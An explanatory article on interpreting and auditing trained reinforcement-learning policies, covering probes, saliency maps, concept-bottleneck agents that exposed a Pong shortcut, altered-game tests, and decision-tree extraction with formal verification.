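# Interpretability and auditing of learned agent policies

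## What a learned policy is and what an audit of it asks

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a program playing a video game, a robot arm, or a language model operating a web browser. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does next. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but for hard tasks they usually train one, most often as a neural network, and end up with a policy that works but no explanation of how it works. Interpretability research tries to provide that explanation. An audit is a narrower task in which someone other than the trainer tries to establish, with stated evidence, what the policy will do and why.

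### The agent loop

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical signal of success. At each time step t, the agent is in a state Sₜ and selects an action Aₜ. The environment then returns a numerical reward Rₜ₊₁ and moves to a new state Sₜ₊₁. Often the agent receives only a partial observation of the state, such as one camera image, and the policy may then need a memory of earlier observations.

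Training aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a function π from states to probability distributions over actions. A deterministic policy puts all the probability in a state s on one action a, written π(s) = a.

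### One policy written three ways

Take a grid of three columns and three rows, with a goal in the top right corner. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Number the columns x = 0, 1, 2 from the left and the rows y = 0, 1, 2 from the bottom. A table can hold a complete policy:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2 | right | right | goal |
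| y = 1 | right | right | up |
| y = 0 | right | right | up |

From the bottom left corner the agent needs four steps, so with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9³ = 0.729, the highest any policy can achieve from there.

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. Only one is needed here. If x is below 2, the agent goes right; otherwise, it goes up.

A small neural network can compute the same thing. It has two hidden units, whose values are its activations:

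h₁ = max(0, 0.6x + 0.5y + 0.2)

h₂ = max(0, 0.7x − 0.5y + 1.1)

The network outputs "right" if h₁ + h₂ is below 3 and "up" otherwise. On this grid both units stay positive, the y terms cancel, and the sum is 1.3, 2.6 or 3.9 depending on the column. So the network gives the same action as the table and the tree in all eight cells.

### What "opaque" means

Anyone can do that cancellation on paper, but even this small network shows why parameters are hard to interpret. All of them are visible, yet none of them means "right-hand edge", and the row number feeds into both hidden units although it has no effect on the action. A network that plays a video game from pixels may have millions of such parameters, and nobody has a short piece of algebra that simplifies them.

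Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if it is proprietary. A learned policy is opaque even to the people who trained it because it is so complicated, and disclosing it does not change that. One source of the difficulty is that single neurons often encode several unrelated concepts at once, which *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) names as a key challenge in auditing agents. The unit h₁ above is a mild case, since its value mixes column and row.

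### Why a high score does not settle the goal

In four cells of the grid, moving right and moving up both lie on a shortest path. This gives 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies with the highest possible return from every cell, so they can't be distinguished by score.

Even perfect knowledge of the behaviour does not single out one reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that different reward functions can induce exactly the same behaviour, in which case no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Potential shaping is a long-known example. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state, with zero at the goal, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Along any route, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ of the starting state. This is the same for all routes,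 so the best policies stay the best. Someone watching the grid agent could therefore never learn whether its trainer rewarded only arrival or also progress on the way.

Skalse and colleagues point out that such ambiguity is harmless where all the candidate rewards lead to the same outcome. The problem arises when the rewards agree in training but lead to different outcomes afterwards. Suppose the trainer meant the grid agent to find a piece of cheese, and the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. The network above gets a perfect score there, even though it has no input for cheese. If the cheese is then moved to the top left corner, the agent still walks along the bottom row and up the right-hand side to an empty cell.

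*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. It compares a true goal with a proxy goal, a different reward function that mostly calls for the same behaviour in training. A level (one layout of the environment) is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy does badly by the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that is optimal for the proxy then loses at most α in average return on the true goal. Real training stops short of the optimum, and if the accepted shortfall is α or more, such a policy can pass as near-optimal. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

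To see how likely this failure is, the same researchers trained agents in three kinds of maze, varying α from one level in 100,000 to one in ten. Under standard training on randomly drawn levels, agents in two of the mazes kept following the proxy until about 10% of levels distinguished the goals. In the third, 1% was enough. On distinguishing levels, the failing agents still earned a high return as measured by the proxy. This combination of intact competence and a wrong goal is called goal misgeneralisation. The experimenters knew which proxy to look for because they had built it in, but an auditor of someone else's policy has to guess what the proxy might be.

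"Pursuing a goal", in this usage, describes a pattern of behaviour across situations. It carries no claim about wishes or awareness.

### Skills and meta-policies

Many tasks fall into stretches, and researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning build agents around that fact. Their basic unit is the skill, or option. Klissarov and colleagues define it by three parts:

- an initiation set, which fixes the states where the skill may start;
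- a sub-policy, which picks the actions while the skill runs;
- a termination function, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

A high-level policy, here called the meta-policy, selects which skill to run next. In the simplest arrangement, it selects again only after the current skill ends, so it may make only a handful of decisions over hundreds of small steps.

The grid policy can be written in this form with two skills. The first can start wherever x is below 2, moves right, and stops at the right-hand edge. The second starts at that edge, moves up, and stops at the goal. Together they produce exactly the same actions as the plain table, so an auditor cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has skills inside it.

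The origin of a hierarchy therefore matters to an auditor. A designer may specify the skills, such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", and anyone can then see which one is active. Or the designer may supply only numbered slots and let training determine what skill goes in each, a problem known as option discovery. The auditor can still see that skill 3 is running, but the number often doesn't describe what the skill does. Some discovery methods only require that different indices produce distinguishable behaviour, and Klissarov and colleagues caution that not all hierarchical algorithms give interpretable results.

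Structure can also form in a network that has no slots. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes a 2016 study in which Zahavy and colleagues grouped the internal activations of a network that had learned to play Atari games. They concluded that the network had organised the game states hierarchically, though it was not designed to. Such a hierarchy is hard to recover because no boundary in the parameters separates one skill from the next.

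### The questions an auditor may ask

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific desiderata. Checking a policy against its desiderata means answering questions that need quite different kinds of evidence.

To find out what an agent will do in a given situation, the auditor puts it in that situation and observes what it does, several times if the policy is random. The result applies only to that situation.

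Asking what a policy is pursuing means asking how it acts across many situations, especially those where the candidate goals would call for different actions. A thousand runs with the cheese in the corner cannot show whether the policy is pursuing the cheese or the corner, because both goals call for the same actions.

An auditor may ask whether a policy plans. Klissarov and colleagues use "planning" to mean producing or improving decisions by computing with a model of the environment. Good behaviour is weak evidence of planning. For example, the table above always gives a shortest path but contains no forecasts. To show that a network plans, an auditor has to find representations of future moves or states inside it and show that the chosen action depends on them.

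An auditor may ask whether there is any situation in which a policy fails. One example is enough to show that there is. If a search finds no failures, that result depends on both the policy and how the search was done, and the auditor may not be able to separate the two.

An auditor can ask whether a property can be proved for all states. On the grid, proving that the agent reaches the goal within four steps takes eight checks. An agent that sees through a camera has far too many possible inputs to check individually, so a proof has to cover whole regions of inputs at once.

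### Families of method and the access they need

The developer's choice of what access to give determines how many of these questions an auditor can investigate. Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box access (submitting inputs and seeing outputs), grey-box access (also seeing some internal information, such as activations) and white-box access (everything, including weights and the ability to retrain). They use a separate category, outside-the-box access, for documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. An intermediate arrangement lets auditors run any procedure on a system without being able to copy its parameters.

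A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a named concept from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the linear form as g(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations and the researcher fits W and b to labelled examples. Probes need recorded activations, so grey-box access can suffice. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) critically reviews the method's use on language models. The method's main limitation appears even in the toy network, where the formula 1.08h₁ − 0.92h₂ + 0.8 recovers the row number y almost exactly. A probe for "row" would score close to perfect, even though the network's actions never depend on the row. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the probe may be too weak to extract information that is there.

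Causal interventions address the gap. The researcher changes activations or weights while the network runs and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. Adding 0.5 to h₁ and subtracting 0.5 from h₂ moves the probe's reading up one row but leaves the action the same. With the agent in the middle column, adding 0.6 to h₁ and 0.7 to h₂ instead changes the action from right to up, which shows that the network uses the column. Interventions need white-box access or the no-copying arrangement. They can also mislead by forcing a network into conditions it never meets. In the top left cell, the first change would set h₂ to −0.4, a value the unit cannot produce. It is also unclear how well explanations of a network's internals scale. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful ones come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and agents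 bring further difficulties.

A surrogate is a readable model, such as a decision tree, fitted to imitate an opaque policy. Its fidelity is the share of states, in some stated set, where the two choose the same action. Fitting a surrogate requires only recorded states and actions, so black-box access is often enough. The danger is assuming that the policy chooses its actions in the same way as the surrogate. For example, the news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts reoffending, and race was important in the approximation. Rudin and colleagues say ProPublica wrongly inferred from this that race was important in COMPAS itself.

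Rudin and colleagues would rather avoid opaque models and train a policy that is readable from the start, by adding a penalty for complexity to the training objective or by restricting the policy's form. There is then no separate copy that could differ from the original, but someone has to choose this approach before training, which an outside auditor seldom can. They also dispute that readability reduces accuracy in general, but their evidence comes from tabular data and image recognition, and they list interpretable reinforcement learning among ten open challenges. At least one restriction has a known drawback for agents. Klissarov and colleagues note that limiting an agent to a fixed set of skills may rule out the best behaviour.

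Behavioural tests use only the policy's inputs and outputs. An auditor can watch ordinary runs, build levels where two goals call for different actions, or train an opponent to find weaknesses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the black-box access these tests require as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system whatever its inner workings. Casper and colleagues agree that such access is useful but argue that it is not sufficient. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so the results depend on which ones they choose, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

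Formal proof is the most demanding kind of audit. The auditor states a property in logic, and software either proves that it holds for every state in a defined set or returns a state that violates it. This requires the policy's full parameters and, for properties that unfold over time, a model of the environment. A decision tree is easier to check than a network because it divides the states into regions with one action each. Statistical model checking, a related technique, samples runs and reports a degree of confidence, so it is closer to testing than to proof.

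### How surveys classify the field

Research on explaining such agents is called explainable reinforcement learning, and it has no agreed classification. Saulières describes several earlier schemes. Puiutta and Veith sort methods by scope (one action or the whole policy) and by timing (readable by design or explained after training). Milani and colleagues separate the features that influence a decision, the training experiences behind it, and the long-term behaviour of the policy. Dazeley and colleagues base theirs on a psychological account of how people explain behaviour.

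Saulières classifies methods by what they explain and how. He counts 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Half of the policy-level works (88) present the policy in a readable form. Of these, 54 train a readable policy directly and 34 fit a readable surrogate to an existing policy. For single actions, the most common tool is the saliency map, a heat map over the agent's input image that marks the pixels that mattered most for its choice.

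Probes and causal interventions have no class of their own in this scheme. The closest class is a group of three works that visualise a network's internal activations. Formal checking appears among the neighbouring fields that Saulières recommends to his colleagues. He covers papers up to 2024. Of the 238 works he places fully within the field, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method, and only 55 test them on users, so there is little published evidence for ranking one method above another.

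## A Pong player that follows the wrong paddle

In the Atari game Pong, trained agents can reach high scores while relying on the wrong object. Researchers found this by training a second kind of agent whose decisions they could read, then confirmed it by altering the game. Saliency maps did not reveal the problem.

### The game and its shortcut

In Pong, two paddles move up and down on opposite sides of the screen. The agent controls the right paddle and the game's program controls the left. A side gets a point when the other misses the ball, and the first to reach 21 wins. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

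The opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height matches the ball's after a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%.

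An agent can therefore meet the ball by moving its paddle towards the height of either the ball or the opponent's paddle. In ordinary play, both rules lead to nearly the same place. The second rule is a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task is about. The ball's position determines where the opponent goes, but the opponent affects the ball only when they touch. The shortcut therefore fails as soon as anything other than the ball stops or moves the opponent.

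Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable signal. This is a plausible explanation for why training favoured the indirect cue, but they don't test it separately.

### What a saliency map can and cannot show

One common way to make a saliency map is to blur a small patch of the screen, run the network on the altered image, and record how much its output changes. Repeating this across the screen produces the map. Other methods mask whole objects or calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

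Delfosse and colleagues made such maps for conventional networks trained on Pong with two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. This shows that all three affect the network's output, but not how the network uses them. A good player would track the ball, position its own paddle and aim past the opponent, so its map could highlight all three. But blurring the opponent would also change the output of a network that uses the opponent's vertical position as a stand-in for the ball's.

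Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already made this argument about saliency maps for game-playing agents in general. They searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 such claims in total. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation of the policy. Only three had additional experimental evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps from other runs. Some claims were impossible to test. One paper reported that its agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that to be false.

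They also object that blurring a patch produces an image the game could never draw, so the network's response to it may not mean much. They recommend changing the state of the game instead and letting the game draw the new picture. In Pong, that would mean moving the opponent's paddle rather than blurring it. Such changes also risk what Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention, in which the experimenter unintentionally alters something relevant besides the intended target.

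To make claims testable, they suggest a fixed form: a set of concepts is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. Their first example is Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A gap in the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball through to destroy the bricks at the top. Agents that open tunnels are famous in the field, and the saliency map of a trained agent was bright around the tunnel. In the suggested form, the claim is that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves its paddle to send the ball there.

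If that is right, the bright area should move when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this in a version of the game whose state they could edit. They shifted the bricks sideways, and they also mirrored them, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle. The brightness pattern did not carry over to the new tunnel, so a tunnel's presence cannot be what made the original patch bright.

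This is evidence against one popular claim, for one trained agent. It tests the saliency map but doesn't measure where the agent actually sends the ball. Still, it supports the paper's conclusion that a saliency map is a source of hypotheses, which need a separate experiment before anyone relies on them.

### An agent with named intermediate steps

A concept bottleneck is a layer in a model where every value stands for something a person has named, and through which all information must pass on its way to the output. Delfosse and colleagues built agents with several such layers in a row and called them SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A SCoBot chooses an action in three steps:

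1. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects. Each has a type, such as "ball" or "enemy paddle", and properties such as its current and previous position, size and colour.
2. A relation extractor applies a fixed set of functions to that list. The functions include the distance between two objects along each axis, and the speed of an object.
3. An action selector maps those relations to an action. It starts as a small neural network, which learns by playing. An extraction algorithm then converts it into a decision tree.

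In symbols, the chain is s → Ω → Γ → a, where s is the recent frames, Ω the objects, Γ the relations and a the action. For any frame, a person can follow the path through the tree and see which relations determined the action. In the game Skiing, for example, one agent steered right because the horizontal distance to the left-hand flag was more than 15 pixels, which is a sensible reason.

In Pong, the path depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent largely ignored the ball's position. The researchers looked closely at the opponent's movement only after seeing this, and they discovered that the opponent follows the ball.

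The researchers fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again, so that the agent could no longer compute any relation involving it. They also tested agents on a version of Pong in which the opponent is invisible but still plays.

| Agent | Score on ordinary Pong | With the opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| SCoBot with all objects | 17.2 | about as bad as random play |
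| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 | still able to play |
| Conventional network (PPO) | 16.4 | about as bad as random play |
| Random play | −20.7 | – |

The scores of the two SCoBots on ordinary Pong differ by far less than the variation in their results, which was almost 2 points, so an auditor who saw only those scores could not tell the flawed agent from the repaired one. The similar scores also show that good play doesn't require the shortcut. A second remedy, which removed nothing, was to give agents an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball. These agents did not come to rely on the opponent.

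One limit of this method is that the experiments took their almost perfect object lists from the game's memory, not from the image. To imitate a real detector, the researchers hid objects 5% of the time and added errors of about 3 pixels to their positions. Versions that kept the neural action selector still learned comparable policies in eight of nine games. A harder problem is that someone has to choose the concepts. A list of objects doesn't include the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, for instance, and Delfosse and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

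The tree also explains only the SCoBot. It cannot show that the conventional network uses the same shortcut, because the two policies were learned separately. Evidence about the conventional network has to come from its behaviour.

### Hiding and freezing the opponent

The agent's collapse when its opponent is hidden is part of that evidence. The ball is still visible and the agent could still catch it, so a network that had learned to track the ball should have kept returning it. But the agent may also have failed because the network had never seen a screen without a left-hand paddle. An unfamiliar image can make a network perform badly even if it doesn't use the missing object to find the ball.

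A second alteration mostly avoids this problem. All three objects stay on the screen, but the opponent freezes whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This should make the game easier, because the opponent starts from the wrong place when the ball comes back. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues ran this test on a range of agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). The DQN agent's score fell from 19 to −15 and the PPO agent's from 18 to −15.

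Other agents did much better. IMPALA, an algorithm with a larger network, went from 9 to 6, a change within measurement uncertainty. Two PPO agents that received images with everything but the objects masked out went from 18 and 19 to 12. So training on Pong doesn't inevitably produce the shortcut, and agents with the same score on the ordinary game can differ greatly in how much they depend on it.

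The shortcut hypothesis predicts a large drop, but an auditor could run a more specific test by freezing the opponent at different heights and recording whether the agent's paddle moves to the opponent's height each time. This would distinguish a policy that follows the opponent from one that merely plays badly when something looks unusual.

### Testing agents on easier games

The frozen opponent is one of more than 200 alterations in HackAtari, a collection that Blüml and colleagues built to look for similar failures in other games. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so the alterations overwrite values in the game's memory while it runs. Most make the game easier or change only its appearance. An agent that fails on a harder game may have learned the task correctly and simply lack the skill, but lack of skill is a less likely explanation when an agent fails on an easier one.

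Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of conventional agent on 17 games with 32 alterations. They also tested several agents that work from objects. All the agents had trained only on the ordinary games. The researchers also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one alteration each. Each person practised a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played its ordinary and altered forms for 15 minutes each. Of the 160 who finished, 128 remained in the analysis.

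These are some of the scores, with the ordinary game first and the altered game second:

| Game and alteration | PPO | IMPALA | People | Random play, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 | −21 |
| Boxing: player's figure turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 | 1 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 | 126 |
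| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 | 1 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 | 202 |

Blüml and colleagues measure each change relative to random play. If M is an agent's score and R is the score of random play, then

change = [(M − R) on the altered game − (M − R) on the ordinary game] ÷ |M − R| on the ordinary game

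A value of −100% means the agent has fallen to the level of random play. For PPO on Pong, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions, so M − R falls from 38.6 to 5.6, a change of −85%. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the conventional agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. SCoBots with decision trees lost less than 30% on nine of the 15. People improved on 13, did slightly worse on Bank Heist and did clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man.

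The human results are good evidence that most of these alterations do not make the games harder, but they are weaker as a comparison of people's and agents' abilities. People were beginners with plenty of room to improve, and they always played the altered game last, after the most practice. The instructions could also describe the alteration, which no agent was told about. For example, the example page for Freeway told players that all cars had stopped. On Pong, people were close to random play in both versions, and their three-point gain counts as a 55% improvement because the formula divides by a small number. The researchers also chose alterations that they already expected agents to fail on and people to cope with, so the 15 games are not a fair sample of possible changes. A footnote defines the "intelligence" in the paper's title narrowly, as the ability to adapt to simplified versions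 of a task.

### What a failure on an altered game shows

When an agent's performance collapses after a single change, its policy must depend on whatever was changed. Boxing is the clearest example in the table. Only the colour of the player's own figure changes, and the conventional agents drop from near-perfect scores to roughly a draw.

The reason the policy depends on it can be less clear. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the way also earns points. Delfosse and colleagues had found that punching earns more than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Unsurprisingly, they score nothing once the monkeys are gone. The agents had learned to do what the points rewarded, so the scoring is as much at fault as the policy. When the researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey, their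 SCoBots completed the level. In Pong, by contrast, the reward was right, but the agent found a fragile way to earn it.

We learn much less when an agent keeps its score. PPO lost fairly little when the shields in Space Invaders moved, which suggests that it doesn't depend on their exact position. The result doesn't show whether the agent relies on other features. Somebody also has to think of each alteration. In Pong, the idea came from reading a decision tree, after researchers had spent years training agents on the game and looking at their saliency maps. A fixed collection of alterations such as HackAtari helps, but Blüml and colleagues warn that as it becomes popular, developers may fit their agents to those alterations.

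### Recovering the rules of the game

Auditors could rely less on guesswork if a tool automatically worked out what causes what in the environment. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml et al., 2025) proposes such a tool, called COMET. It produces a causal world model, a set of equations that describe how each part of the game changes from one step to the next. An auditor with a correct model of Pong could see that the ball's position determines the opponent's, and would know to test what happens when the opponent stops following the ball.

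COMET starts from recorded play and a list of the objects in each frame. It uses symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit the data, to match each visible property to a value in the game's memory. For example, it may find that the ball's height equals a certain memory value minus 14. It then searches for the formula that updates this memory value. If that formula contains a new memory value, such as the ball's vertical speed, COMET searches for the formula that updates it too, and continues until no new values appear. Finally, a language model labels each value with its probable meaning.

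Dillies and colleagues tried this on Pong and Freeway, using about 8,000 steps of human play. The memory values that COMET matched to visible properties agreed with a list other researchers had published. The team checked values that are not directly visible by changing them and watching the effect. When they set the ball's horizontal speed to zero, for instance, the ball moved straight up and down.

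However, COMET made a mistake in Pong that closely resembles the agents' own. It concluded that the opponent's speed equals the ball's vertical speed. This rule is simpler than the true one, which compares the positions of the ball and the paddle, and it fits the recorded play almost all the time. Dillies and colleagues suggest that COMET could change the ball's speed during play and check whether the opponent's movement changes directly with it, or that a language model could pick the more sensible rule. They had not yet built either check into the tool.

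COMET also needs access to the game's internal memory, which is not available for most environments outside a simulator. It produces a model of the game rather than of any policy, so an auditor would still have to test the agent. Dillies and colleagues hope that such models will help agents avoid shortcuts, but they did not train an agent with either of the two models they extracted.

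## Decision trees, state machines and rules extracted from trained networks

Delfosse and colleagues could read their Pong agent's decisions because they had built the agent to be readable. Most networks are not built that way, so an auditor has to extract a readable policy from them, and researchers have done this with decision trees, state machines and lists of rules. Software can prove properties of a small tree that it often can't prove of a network, and people can follow some of the extracted policies by eye. But these advantages apply only to the extracted policy, and what an auditor learns about the original network depends on how closely the two match. Equal scores are weak evidence of a match.

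### Growing a tree by imitation

The simplest way to extract a decision tree from a network is to record the network while it plays, then fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. This tends to go wrong because mistakes accumulate. Once the tree makes a wrong move, it is in a state that the network would not have reached, so the recording may contain no similar example. The DAgger algorithm avoids this by letting the tree play and recording which action the network would choose in each state the tree reaches.

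Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, combined this with a measure of how much a mistake can cost. Their algorithm, VIPER, uses two quantities. Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the network from then on. V(s) is the return to expect if the network chooses the action in s as well. VIPER then works as follows:

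1. Let the current policy play and record the states it visits. The network itself plays in the first round, and the latest tree plays in every later one.
2. Label each state with the action the network would choose there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state the weight V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), which is the network's value minus the value of the worst action.
4. Draw a training set from the data, choosing states in proportion to their weights.
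5. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard procedure that adds one yes-or-no question at a time.
6. Repeat, and at the end keep the tree that does best on held-out data.

Suppose one state has two actions worth 10 and 9, so its weight is 10 − 9 = 1, and another has two actions worth 10 and 0, so its weight is 10. Choosing the worse action loses one point in the first state and ten in the second, so each visit to the second state counts ten times as much.

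Weighting matters when a tree is too small to match the network in every state. Suppose two states end up in the same leaf, so the tree has to choose one action for both. The network goes left in the first state, where the wrong action loses 1 point, and right in the second, where the wrong action loses 10. The data contain three visits to the first state for every visit to the second. Without weights, the tree learns to go left, which agrees with the network in three visits out of four but loses 10 points on the fourth. If each visit is weighted by the points a wrong action would lose, right has a total weight of 10 and left has 3, so the tree learns to go right. It then agrees with the network in one visit out of four but loses only 3 points in total.

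With more than two actions, the weight reflects the worst possible mistake and may overstate how bad the tree's actual mistake is. For networks that output only action probabilities, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability in place of Q.

The weights made the trees much smaller. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 and DAgger 3,459. VIPER's tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes.

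### What the proofs cover

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can check them. They proved four properties:

| Task | Tree size | What they proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes | The repaired system never loses | under 5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes are enough | The pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, staying in place | 3 nodes, with a formula in each leaf | The pole settles upright after a small disturbance | 3.9 seconds |
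| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | The action stays the same under small changes to five states | under 3 seconds per state |

Toy Pong replaces the opponent with a wall. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen, and the game ends when the ball gets past it. To prove that the tree never loses, the researchers wrote the ball's movement and the tree's choices as linear formulas. They stated that any ball starting in the upper half of the screen will be on its way back up within 40 steps. A ball on its way up always reaches the upper half again, so a proof for 40 steps covers a game of any length. They used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, to look for a case in which the statement fails.

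Z3 found a failure in the tree, although the tree had played perfectly in ordinary tests. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. Z3 found no further failures after either of two fixes. One fix added a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problem region, and the other made the paddle one unit longer. The longer paddle is a change to the game, which an auditor of a real system usually can't make.

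In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. A tree with a single question gets a perfect score while moving the cart to the right. The proof for this task covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright.

The researchers also tried to prove that a cart-pole tree is stable, meaning that the pole settles upright. Neither the tree nor the network was stable. Both had perfect scores, but the score only requires that the pole not fall. The researchers therefore extracted a new tree from a conventional controller designed for stability. They proved, again for an approximation of the physics, that this tree returns the system to the target from anywhere within 0.03 of it in each of the four state variables.

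There was no set of equations describing Atari Pong, so it wasn't possible to prove anything about winning. Instead, calculations for five random states showed how far the inputs could move before the tree's action changed, with distances between 0.5 and 2.8. The guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of those five states.

All four proofs are about trees. When Bastani and colleagues checked the toy Pong network, it did not have the flaw they had found in its tree, but they could not tell whether it had others. Extraction can therefore add flaws, and it can also remove them. A developer who wants to rely on such a proof has to deploy the tree, because the proof does not cover the network.

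### Which questions are cheap to answer about a tree

In an ordinary decision tree, each question compares one input with a threshold, so the tree's regions are boxes, each with one action. An auditor with a box-shaped region of interest can answer several questions by going through the leaves once:

- To find out whether the policy ever takes a certain action in the region, check whether the region overlaps any box with that action.
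- To find the smallest change to a state that would change the action, measure the distance to every box with a different action and take the shortest.
- To find the share of the region in which the policy takes a certain action, add up the volumes of the overlaps.

The work grows in proportion to the number of leaves. A network has no such list of boxes. If it is built from units like h₁ and h₂ in the grid example, each unit is either zero or positive, and every combination gives a different linear formula. A network with 32 units has up to 2³² combinations, or about 4.3 billion. Verification programs can rule out many combinations at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

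Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, cite a 2020 analysis by Barceló and colleagues for the claim that the computation needed to verify a standard network grows exponentially with its number of parameters. Their own measurements on small networks followed the same pattern. One of their example queries, for the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, is whether the policy would ever push the craft downwards when it is close to the ground. They used randomly generated queries for the measurements because nobody knows how to design a set that covers every risk.

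To compare trees with networks directly, Bastani and colleagues also trained a separate Pong network and checked it at the same five states with Reluplex, a program for verifying networks. Four of the checks took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. Kohler and colleagues object that the programs for checking trees and networks differ too much for these times to be a fair comparison of the policies. This is a reasonable objection, but it doesn't affect the argument about boxes.

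Questions about many steps are harder to answer, even when the policy is a tree. The 31-node tree has 16 leaves, so a 40-step game of toy Pong could in principle pass through them in 16⁴⁰ sequences, or about 10⁴⁸. Most of these are physically impossible, and Z3 does not have to check them one by one, but a short list of boxes no longer guarantees a quick answer.

### A good score from a poor copy

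VIPER is designed to preserve the network's score, which is different from copying its choices. The paper illustrates the difference with an example, given here with numbers filled in. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor and gets 29.5 points for reaching the right-hand end or 30 for taking a side exit near the left-hand end. The best policy goes left and takes the exit. An imitator that always goes left matches the best policy in every state on the way except the one with the exit, but scores nothing, while an imitator that always goes right makes the wrong choice in almost every state and scores 29.5.

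The second imitator is clearly the better policy to deploy, but it is useless to an auditor who wants to know where the original agent was heading.

The Atari Pong tree raises a similar doubt. The network it imitates takes the screen image as input, which includes the opponent's paddle, but the tree's inputs describe only the ball and the player's own paddle. If the network relied on the opponent's paddle, the tree could not show this and would instead show a policy that follows the ball. The perfect score doesn't rule this out, because following either the ball or the opponent's paddle wins ordinary games.

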